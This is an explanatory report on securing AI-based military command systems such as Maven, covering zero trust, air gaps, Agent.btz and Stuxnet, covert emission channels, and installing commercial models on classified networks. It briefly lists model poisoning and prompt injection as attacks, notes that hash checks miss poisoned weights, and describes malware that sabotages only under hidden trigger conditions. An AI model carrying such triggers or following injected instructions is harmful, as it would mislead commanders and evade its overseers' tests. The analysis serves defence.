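# Zero-trust security and air-gapped networks as defences for AI-based military command systems

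## AI in command networks, and the defences proposed for it

A command system consists of the people, software and networks through which a commander receives information, decides and gives orders. In an AI-based command system, AI models do some of the work that staff officers used to do, such as sorting intelligence, proposing plans or targets, and compiling reports. An enemy who broke into such a system could read or change the commander's information, or shut the system down during a battle.

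Security engineers propose two main defences, air gaps and zero trust. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between the protected network and less trusted ones. Zero trust is a security model in which being inside a network is not enough to gain access, so the system evaluates each request on its own evidence. Most of the public record on their military use is American, partly because the United States publishes budget requests, contracts and technical standards, while many other states do not.

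### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented AI-based command system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops for the American armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The fullest public account of the system's parts is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

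The sensors at the bottom, including drones, satellites and ground radars, supply Maven with data feeds. The version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Many of these sensors use their own data formats. Before Maven, analysts sometimes compared their output by carrying printouts between terminals. A data layer now combines the feeds on a single map.

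The models work on the data in the data layer. Computer-vision models search live video and satellite images and put a yellow box around a possible target, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the label. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. One tool, Maven Agent Studio, gives users assistants that can access internal information and other software. Anthropic's model Claude powered these language functions, and continued to do so after the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on its use. President Trump gave all federal agencies, including the Pentagon, six months to move away from Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was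 about to move all its classified AI work to other models.

Users reach the underlying systems through applications, each built for a particular job such as managing targets or logistics, and some of these applications connect to weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on a detection and turns it into a target. The software then ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Combining these steps is convenient for officers but could also help an intruder, since one account may now give access to functions that used to be in separate systems.

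It is unclear whether Maven is a command system or only a very good map. A former senior defence official told the trade outlet DefenseScoop that these are "two fundamentally different things", and thought it would be "a big deal" to order strikes from inside the platform rather than hand a list of targets to humans for review. The demonstrations suggest that the two are already hard to distinguish. For security, the difference is one of degree, because a commander who relies on a false map will give wrong orders whichever program transmits them.

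The armed forces accept the risk because Maven speeds up targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but Stanley credited Maven with helping the United States strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during its 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure measures pace, not how many of the targets were the right ones. James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

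Funding and responsibility for Maven have changed as it has grown. In a memo of 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. That status gives Maven its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). However, Palantir wrote in 2024 that Project Maven had already become a programme of record in 2023, under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery. The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, and the budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

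In the memo, Feinberg moved Maven's administration from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office and made the research and engineering directorate the authorising official, which formally accepts the risk of letting a system run. These were among almost two dozen tasks, all due within about six months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure rigorous testing, but a former official suspected that the hurry had left "a lot of flaws" in the system's security, though he or she named none. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the transition as ordered and due by a set date.

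Maven has also spread beyond the United States. NATO runs its own copy, and an alliance official told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, that NATO hosts it on its own servers in its own data centre and controls every update. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the price at $300 million.

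### Zero trust

The usual definition of zero trust comes from *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owners regard as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each user, device or program only the access its current task needs.

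The definition is easiest to understand by contrast with the older practice, in which an organisation put strong defences around the edge of its network and gave broad access to anyone who had passed them. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the departure area is then trusted. An attacker who gets past the checkpoint can move around freely. Zero trust puts the checks as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, so that very little lies in the trusted area behind each check. The idea has partly military roots. The Defense Department published an early version under the name "black core" before the analyst John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust".

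Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. In a command system this would include a target database, a video server and the AI models themselves.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever it starts. A request from a desk inside headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Permission to use one resource gives no automatic permission to use another.
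4. The policy that decides on access is dynamic. It takes in the identity of the requester, the state of the device, past behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day or a reported attack.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently. It may refuse a device with a known weakness altogether.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access, and the system can repeat both while a session is running.
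7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets of zero trust as ideals that an organisation may not fully implement, and they expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences.

A zero-trust network controls access through three components. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request and records the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path between the requester and the resource. The enforcement point sits on that path, lets approved traffic through and cuts the connection when the administrator signals it to do so. The components exchange instructions over a control plane, the administrative layer from which an organisation configures a network and sets permissions. This layer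 is separate from the channels that carry ordinary data. Anyone who captured it could rewrite the rules for everyone else, so Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero-trust network.

### One request, from tap to file

Suppose an officer in a field headquarters wants to open a target file on a tablet. The file holds the coordinates and recent images of a suspected missile launcher. Rose and colleagues work through a civilian case in which an employee with a laptop needs a personnel database, and the same steps apply here.

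The officer unlocks the tablet with a smart card and a PIN and taps the file. A small program on the tablet intercepts the request before it reaches the target database. NIST calls this program a device agent, a term unrelated to AI agents. The program sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine, and the engine weighs five kinds of evidence.

The engine first checks which file the officer wants, through which application, and whether that application is on the approved list. It then looks up the officer's account, privileges and login result, and may consider whether the hour and place are normal for this person. Rose and colleagues want organisations to assign privileges individually, so being an intelligence officer should not by itself give access to every intelligence file. Next, the engine compares the tablet with the organisation's records to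 check whether it belongs to the unit, has the latest security updates and is running unaltered software. It can refuse a request from an unknown tablet even if the officer's card is valid.

The fourth kind of evidence is the set of requirements for opening the file. Those who look after the data and those responsible for the mission should write these requirements together, and they might require a certain clearance, two-factor login or a connection from a particular network. Last, the engine checks threat intelligence, such as a warning that attackers have found a vulnerability in this model of tablet. The organisation can choose how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

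If the answer is yes, the administrator sends the tablet and the gateway in front of the target database what they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key. The tablet and gateway then open an encrypted channel, and the file appears. The officer may well be able to read it but not edit it. The administrator can pause the session to demand a fresh login, and it closes the channel when the work is finished, time runs out or a security alert comes in. If the officer then wants the original drone video, which is stored on another server, the process starts again.

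Having an account is therefore only one factor in the decision to grant access. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), a Marine obtained a Maven account by registering a digital certificate with the NGA, applying through the Maven portal and waiting for a manual review. This kind of review establishes whether someone should have an account, while the policy engine decides whether that person, on a particular device, should have a particular file at that moment. The policy engine does not assess whether the file's contents are true, because none of the five kinds of evidence bears on that.

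Rose and colleagues wrote mainly for civilian, unclassified systems. By law, NIST's standards do not bind national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. The Pentagon has its own zero-trust programme and deadlines.

### Classification, impact levels and the air gap

How isolated a military network is from others depends on the information it carries. The United States classifies information by how much its disclosure could harm national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The Pentagon separates its networks along the same lines. Its everyday network, NIPRNet, carries unclassified material, some of it sensitive. SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and a separate network carries Top Secret material.

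The Pentagon uses a scale of impact levels for cloud services, whose computers may belong to a contractor. Level 2 is for information the public may see, level 4 for controlled but unclassified information, level 5 for more sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 for data up to Secret. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist, and Top Secret clouds fall outside the scale. A U.S. Marine Corps message on chatbots, *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), matches level 5 to NIPRNet and level 6 to SIPRNet.

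Maven is now available across these divisions. The Marines' first general licence covered only SIPRNet, but since 1 October 2026 every Marine command has been allowed to use Maven on any applicable network its people are authorised to access (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

In the strict sense, an air-gapped network has no connection to less trusted networks, by cable or by radio. Data crosses the gap only when a person carries it, usually on a disk or a memory stick. A laboratory or a single weapons site can work like this. Everything the network needs must already be inside it or be brought in by hand, including software updates and, for AI, a great deal of computing power. Mazol complained in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and wanted Congress to fund government-owned ones.

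People also use "air-gapped" loosely, for any network with no direct link to the public internet. SIPRNet is air-gapped only in this sense. It connects American headquarters, bases and ships around the world, and its traffic can share long-distance lines with other traffic, kept separate by encryption. Defending a network with so many entry points is very different from defending one locked room. SIPRNet also links to networks of other classifications through two kinds of equipment.

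A cross-domain solution is a controlled gateway that inspects data and passes it between networks with different classification levels. A typical gateway for files checks that each file is a permitted type, rebuilds it to remove hidden code, and searches it for labels or words that should not reach the other network. A human reviewer must approve some transfers.

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in one direction only. The usual design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with no return fibre, so a software error cannot reverse the flow. Because no reply can come back, the sender cannot confirm that a message has arrived, and operators have to build in repetition or error correction. A diode that points into a secret network lets drone video in and stops secrets from leaving by that route, but it does not stop a harmful file from entering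 with the video.

Maven could hardly run behind a strict air gap, at least in its present form. Nobody could carry 179 live feeds across by hand in time for them to be useful, and one of Maven's functions is to send approved intelligence to allies' networks. A system like this needs a separated network with guarded connections to others, and its security depends heavily on those guards.

### The two defences together

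An organisation can use zero trust inside a closed network, although writers sometimes present it as a replacement for one. Rose and colleagues state that the principles suit "any classification or sensitivity level". On SIPRNet, for example, the border would keep most outsiders from sending any request, while policy engines inside would limit what a requester could reach. The officer with the tablet would go through the same checks as before, on a network that the public internet cannot reach directly.

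When zero trust is combined with an air gap, the policy engine may have to work from old information, because news of attacks and updates for devices must come through a gateway or be carried in by hand, which probably delays them. A field headquarters can also lose its link to the policy engine, and unlike a bank, it can't close until the link returns. Its commander therefore needs a rule, made in advance, for whether to refuse everyone access or keep trusting people the engine recently approved.

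NIST calls a requester a "subject", a term that covers programs as well as people. It therefore includes AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, data and memory. The Pentagon intends to have many such agents through a project called Agent Network.

### Testers and attacks

Armed forces test such defences partly by attacking them. A red team of friendly testers attacks a system as an enemy would, often without warning the people who run it. A blue team monitors the network and tries to detect and stop the attack. In a purple team, attackers and defenders test together, fix the weaknesses they find and test again. This speeds up repairs, but it doesn't realistically test the defenders' alertness because they know the attack is coming.

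Five kinds of attack recur in the public record on these systems:

- Stolen credentials: an intruder logs in as a legitimate user.
- Infected media: a memory stick or disk carries malicious software into a closed network.
- Poisoned models: an attacker plants material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves.
- Prompt injection: a model follows instructions that somebody has hidden in the data it reads.
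- Misuse by insiders: people with valid access use it for purposes that nobody approved.

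## Agent.btz and Stuxnet: how malware crossed air gaps

The best-documented attacks on isolated networks used infected media. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz got into classified US military networks. Around the same time, another program, Stuxnet, attacked an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Neither attack involved AI, but one of the networks Agent.btz infected was SIPRNet, where Maven now runs. Files still enter SIPRNet in some of the same ways.

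### Agent.btz

Agent.btz was not sophisticated. Shachtman reported in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (2010) that it was a variant of a three-year-old worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, whose risk the security company Symantec had rated "very low". The fullest account of the infection is Nakashima's *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (2011), which draws on interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. The malware had circulated on the internet for months, and in June 2008 it appeared on a NATO government's military computers. In October, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found it on SIPRNet. It had also infected the separate network for Top Secret material.

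William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, gave the official account in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). Someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware loaded itself onto a Central Command network. Nakashima's sources thought it more likely that a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan, where most of the infections occurred, had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the one that started the infection. In both accounts the malware arrived on a flash drive, which surprised the Pentagon. Lynn said in a speech, summarised by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, that before this "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

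Once on a computer, Agent.btz copied itself onto any memory stick plugged into it, and the stick infected the next computer. It relied on a Windows feature that automatically started programs on a newly inserted drive. The malware also looked for documents to steal, but it needed instructions from a master computer on what to take and how to send it. It therefore kept sending out signals, called beacons, which an NSA analyst noticed.

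Lynn called the infection a "digital beachhead" from which data could flow to foreign servers. It is unclear whether any did. SIPRNet and the Top Secret network had very few connections to the public internet, and officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that Agent.btz had reached its master computer or delivered secrets. An officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman that it was "all unclear". On this evidence, separation from the internet did not prevent the infection, but it probably stopped the malware from sending documents out.

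In the clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, the NSA team worked overnight to plan a program that would answer the beacon with an order to shut down. They drove a server to a nearby office and tested the program there first, to make sure it would not disturb the software that commanders were using in battle. The test succeeded the day after the NSA's director learned of the breach. Staff then had to disconnect infected computers one by one, clean them and reformat their hard drives. New infections fell off in early 2009, but according to Shachtman the whole effort took nearly 14 months.

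Poor records probably delayed the response more than the malware's design did. General Kevin Chilton, who led Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were set up, and could not get an answer in over a month. Some of the people who fought the infection doubted that a spy agency would have used such a weak tool. Lynn replied that it was "tied to a foreign intelligence service", without naming one. The doubt hardly matters for defending a command system, since a worm that was not aimed at SIPRNet would have got in just as easily.

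### The rules that followed

In November 2008 Strategic Command banned memory sticks throughout the Defense Department. Officers in the field objected because many of them used the sticks to download combat images and share reports. In February 2010 the command allowed limited use again, as Garamone reported in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (2010). Only drives that the government had bought and inventoried could be plugged into its computers, and only for essential operations. Units received kits for scanning and filtering the drives, and auditors could check users and drives at random.

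A second set of rules was meant to stop secrets from leaving the network. On 27 November 2010 Cyber Command, which the Pentagon had created partly because of Buckshot Yankee, ordered SIPRNet's users to disable writing to removable media. A notice about the order, *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet*, justified it on the grounds that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur on classified networks". According to the government's charges, an army intelligence analyst had by then passed a huge amount of classified material to WikiLeaks.

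STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of a Pentagon inspection checklist from June 2026, still requires every SIPRNet machine to have writing to removable drives switched off by default. An official must approve by name each person who may transfer data from the network, and a security manager must keep the list. The checklist makes an exception for urgent, short-term operations without fixed facilities, when a tired officer is also most likely to use the nearest drive. Switching off writing doesn't stop malware from entering on a drive that the computer can still read. Preventing that depends on the rules about whose drives may come in and how staff scan them.

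### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers ran the machinery. Engineers program such controllers on ordinary Windows computers, using a Siemens program called Step 7, and these Windows computers are often not connected to any network. Stuxnet had to reach one of them to change what the centrifuges did.

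Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the machines it had infected. In Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections, at five organisations with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. At one organisation, somebody had put the same infected USB key into three computers. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quoted an analysis arguing that the attackers had targeted contractors, who had legitimate access to Natanz and weaker security, and who would sooner or later carry an infected device inside, so the attackers did not need to get through the plant's firewalls and data diodes.

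Symantec describes its reconstruction of the last steps as speculation based on the technical features of the code. Stuxnet spread through an organisation's local network by several routes, including a flaw in Windows printing, shared folders and infected Step 7 project files. Removable drives then carried it across the final gap to the isolated programming computer. Its makers could not count on sending it commands there, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. A newer copy could update an older one on the same local network. Stuxnet also spread far beyond its targets, and by September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran.

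An earlier version had probably arrived by hand. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* described a version that copied itself only by infecting Step 7 project archives, which people passed on by removable drive or email. Two press accounts credit the Dutch intelligence service with getting Stuxnet into the plant in 2007, but they disagree about who brought it in. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* repeated a Yahoo News report that the Dutch had recruited an Iranian engineer. According to Cyber Daily, the newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2024 that a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, apparently brought in an early version with a water pump and did not know what it was. Neither account has been officially confirmed, but in both, someone with a reason to be on the site got the malware across the air gap.

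### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

The early version of Stuxnet secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one part of the plant, and was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute, a Washington think tank that studies nuclear weapons programmes, thought attacking only a third of the cascades might have broken many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

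The later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuge motors. Albright, Brannan and Walrond compared its code with what inspectors knew of the plant in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). The normal maximum for this type of centrifuge was about 1,064 hertz (turns a second). Stuxnet instructed the motors to speed up towards 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, then returned the system to normal and waited 27 days. It then instructed them to slow towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes before returning them to 1,064. The cycle began again after another 27 days.

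At 1,410 hertz, the wall of the aluminium rotor would move at 443 metres per second, near the limit of what the metal can withstand. The motors may never have reached that speed. Stuxnet set them to speed up by about 0.35 hertz each second, which adds only some 317 hertz in a quarter of an hour and takes a centrifuge from 1,064 to about 1,381 hertz. Albright and colleagues thought the rotor might still break, because it could pass a speed at which its own vibrations would destroy it.

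The usual figure for Stuxnet's damage, 1,000 centrifuges, is an inference. Iran removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Inspectors also found 11 of the 18 cascades in one module disconnected. However, perhaps 10% of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet targets. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. In a later paper, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) wrote without these caveats that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000. Output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same winter.

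Stuxnet switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators to a change in centrifuge speed, and it hid its altered code from anyone who inspected the controllers. The people in charge therefore kept making decisions based on false information. An intruder could harm a military command system in the same way by altering a commander's map, without sending any documents out of the network.

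Fast16, a sabotage program older than Stuxnet that researchers analysed in 2026, shows that the same approach works on calculations. It silently changed the results of software that simulates physical events. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judged it almost certainly the work of a state. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reported that it acted only when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a level that uranium reaches only inside an imploding bomb, so a routine test would have given correct answers. Fast16 spread across networks and does not show how malware crosses an air gap, but a planning tool in a command system could fail in the same selective way.

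### The toolkits found since

Agent.btz and Stuxnet are among the 17 malware toolkits compared by ESET (2021), a Slovak security company. These were all the toolkits then known to have been built for air-gapped networks, and four of them had come to light in the first half of 2020. ESET counted only toolkits that had an offline way of passing data between the isolated system and the attacker. All 17 used USB drives for this, attacked Windows and spied on their targets, and at least one could also commit sabotage. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or the Windows AutoRun feature to infect the first isolated machine or to spread from it.

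ESET divided the toolkits by how the malware gets onto the USB drive. Most toolkits first infect an internet-connected computer, often through an email attachment. When someone inserts a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive, and it collects the stolen files when the drive is brought back. This can happen without the person carrying the drive noticing. The rarer kind doesn't use an internet-connected computer, and an agent or accomplice on site seems to prepare the drive and retrieve the files.

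The gap did limit what the attackers could do. About half of the toolkits could only send data out, so their makers had to decide in advance which files to steal. Most of the others accepted only a small set of commands. ESET could count only the toolkits that somebody had found, however. Security companies usually discover malware through reports that their products send back from customers' machines, and an air-gapped machine sends none. Several of the 17 toolkits had operated for years before anyone exposed them.

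Later cases follow the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) described a group that had built two toolkits and used the newer one against a government organisation in the European Union. Some infected machines collected and sorted files, some passed commands and settings to other machines, and some sent the stolen material out. This division of tasks is more flexible than most of what ESET had seen in 2021, and it suggests that attackers still find the effort worthwhile.

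The American rule that admits only approved drives helps keep out drives infected in places like internet cafés, but it also lets attackers know which product to tamper with. Tick, a spying group that mainly targets Japan and South Korea, went after a type of secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company. Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* called the technique uncommon.

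### Leaks by sound, light, heat and radio

A computer's fans make noise, its lights flicker, its processor warms the air and its circuits emit faint radio waves. Malware can vary any of these to encode ones and zeros, and a nearby phone, camera or radio receiver can pick up the signal. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many such channels in the laboratory. Heat passing between two neighbouring computers carried up to 8 bits an hour, and fan noise about 900 bits an hour. Radio waves from a computer's memory carried about 1,000 bits a second over a few metres, and a hard drive's indicator light, watched by a suitable sensor, carried about 4,000 bits a second.

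All these experiments start with malware already on the isolated machine. The attacker has to get it there by other means, most likely a drive or a person, and must also have a receiver close by. ESET knew of alleged leaks of this kind in real attacks but found no publicly documented case, and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. That advice is sensible for most organisations but a little weaker for a command network that a major power wants to read, because an emission leaves no drive for an investigator to find.

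The damage a slow channel can do depends on the size of the secret. A one-terabyte AI model contains 8 trillion bits and would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years, to leak at 1,000 bits a second. An order of 200 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 1,600 bits and would take 1.6 seconds. The table adds a list of 1,000 targets at 100 characters each and, for comparison, a memory stick that copies 100 megabytes a second. The calculations leave out interruptions and the extra bits a noisy channel needs to correct errors.

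| Route out | Order of 200 characters | List of 1,000 targets | Model of one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 8 bits an hour | 8 days | 11 years | 114 million years |
| Fan noise, 900 bits an hour | 1.8 hours | 37 days | 1 million years |
| Radio from memory, 1,000 bits a second | 1.6 seconds | 13 minutes | 250 years |
| Memory stick, 100 megabytes a second | Under a second | Under a second | 2.8 hours |

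An air gap protects bulk data from leaking through emissions far better than it protects short secrets. A large model is too big to steal through fan noise, but an encryption key, a set of coordinates or the time of an attack would easily fit through some of these channels. Even so, an order that takes eight days to leak may be worthless by the time it arrives. Rules about drives matter even to someone who worries only about the model because, as the last row shows, a person with a memory stick can copy all of it in an afternoon.

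### What a working air gap requires

Disconnecting a network is the easy part of protecting it. The cases above show the other measures it needs, most of which depend on people doing dull work reliably.

Control of removable media comes first, because every known toolkit in ESET's study used such media. A written ban is not enough. The Defense Security Service oversaw contractors' handling of secrets, and its *CTO 10-133 Guidance Checklist* required them to disable writing to removable media, test that it was disabled, record each machine and set up regular audits. The checklist covers discs, tapes and memory cards as well as USB sticks. Incoming files need a separate inspection, preferably on a machine that can be wiped if something goes wrong. Commercial AI models have to be brought in by a similar route, and they are far harder to inspect than documents.

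Where data must flow constantly, a data diode can replace carried drives. A diode that only lets data in would have kept Agent.btz from requesting instructions over that link. Stuxnet, which needed no instructions after it arrived, could still have entered in an infected project file. A diode that only lets data out keeps malware from entering over that link, but secrets can still leave through it. Maven needs traffic in both directions, so diodes alone cannot protect it.

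Staff screening is meant to catch willing accomplices. It does little to stop an honest contractor with an infected laptop, who would pass any background check. The organisation therefore has to control what people bring in as well as screen them, and apply the same rules to visiting engineers and suppliers. If the Dutch accounts are right, someone got into Natanz through a job that gave no cause for suspicion.

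Shielding reduces emissions. Long-standing government standards, known as TEMPEST, cover measures such as metal enclosures, filtered power lines and distance between classified and other equipment. Keeping phones out of the room also removes the most convenient receiver. These measures are expensive, and a tent or a vehicle is much harder to shield than a permanent building, so a field headquarters will probably be less protected than the office that planned its network.

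Finally, an air-gapped network needs internal monitoring. The NSA found Agent.btz because its analysts were looking for unusual traffic on a network that others assumed was safe. The clean-up was slow because nobody had a full list of the machines. Ordinary businesses depend on constant reports to an outside security company, but monitoring on an air-gapped network has to work without them. Zero trust can help, since its policy engine needs an inventory of devices and records every request, but it would not have detected that an authorised engineer was opening a project file infected with Stuxnet.

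### The objection that air gaps are a myth

Some security engineers call the air gap a myth. They argue that every useful network takes in data and so has a way in, and that managers who believe in the gap stop looking for intruders. The Pentagon in 2008 fit this description well, by Lynn's own account. The worm that got in was so simple that the separation can hardly have made entry more difficult.

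The usual reply is that an air gap forces attackers to spend more time and resources even when it does not stop them. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, an ESET researcher, said it brings "extra protection" but is "not a silver bullet". Stuxnet is the standard example of the effort required. Symantec estimated that its full development cycle might have taken six months and five to ten core developers, besides testers and managers, and the attackers would have needed a copy of the target's equipment to practise on. They also exploited four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed and signed their files with certificates stolen from two companies.

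The dates complicate that argument. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet had neither the signed files nor the best-known exploit, which let a malicious shortcut on a USB drive run automatically. Those appeared in January and March 2010 respectively, and the centrifuges in the worst-hit module had failed by late January. If Stuxnet broke them, it did so before it had both features. Learning about the plant probably cost more than developing them, and an enemy would need the same kind of knowledge to attack a command network.

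The case that air gaps delay attacks is stronger. Albright and colleagues thought that Stuxnet could have taken months to travel from an infected personal computer to the control systems. Agent.btz sent out requests for instructions but, as far as anyone knows, never received any. Such delays matter to a command system in wartime because plans go out of date. An attacker who cannot reach the malware cannot tell it when an offensive will start, so the sabotage has to run on a timer or wait for an event that the malware can detect without outside instructions. The malware's makers have to choose that trigger before they know how the battle will go.

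## Commercial AI models on classified networks

Armed forces now copy some of the largest commercial AI models onto closed networks. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, normally runs in a data centre owned by its maker or a cloud company, and customers send it questions over the internet. Officers may not send secrets over the internet, so a copy of the model has to be installed on the classified network. The maker then loses its usual means of monitoring, repairing or switching off the model. Whether it keeps any other means of doing so became an issue in court in 2026, after the Pentagon banned Anthropic's model Claude.

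### Getting a model in and keeping it running

The operator of the closed network first needs suitable computers. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and the chips must hold all of them in fast memory to answer questions at a useful speed. The makers of the leading models do not publish their sizes, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so it could barely hold one copy and a few conversations. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a hundred would need up to about a megawatt, plus cooling, in a building approved for secret equipment. A closed network cannot use chips at another site when demand is high, as a commercial service can, so its planners must buy enough for peak wartime demand or decide in advance which users will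 wait.

The weights then move onto the classified network on a disk or through a gateway, which takes hours at most. Staff can check them with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. A matching hash shows that these are the weights the maker sent, but it does not show how the model behaves, so a poisoned model would pass. Some file formats for weights can also hold program code that runs when a computer loads them, so a careful operator accepts only formats that contain nothing but numbers. The drivers and serving software that come with the model need the same inspection as any other program.

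Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights, so testers have to prompt it and examine its responses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested the security of each new Claude model and evaluated it independently before it went into use. Testers gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations, and only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

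A newly installed commercial model has no information about the unit's current operations. The usual remedy is a search program that finds relevant documents and puts passages from them into the prompt. This does not change the weights, so the model retains nothing from the documents after the conversation ends. The search program has to enforce each user's permissions, or an officer could use the model to read the contents of a file that the policy engine would block. The operator can also train the model further on classified material, but the new weights might then reproduce secrets. The weights file therefore becomes classified, and nobody can send it back to the maker for repair.

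Reporting faults is awkward for the same reason. If Claude gives an intelligence officer a bad answer, the prompt that caused it probably contains secrets. Someone has to replace them with harmless details and get permission to release the new prompt, which may no longer produce the fault. Alternatively, the Pentagon can give access to an Anthropic engineer with a security clearance. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that this may happen, but adds that such engineers would work only on the Pentagon's behalf and under its supervision.

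To update Claude, Anthropic also has to train a new model to replace the old one, rather than changing it piece by piece as a software company would a word processor. The copying, checking and testing then start again.

### From GPT-4 to the agreements of 2026

Microsoft announced an early installation of this kind in May 2024. It told Bloomberg that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a cloud that has no internet connection and serves American intelligence agencies. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, said the work had taken 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read files but not learn from them. About 10,000 people could in theory use it.

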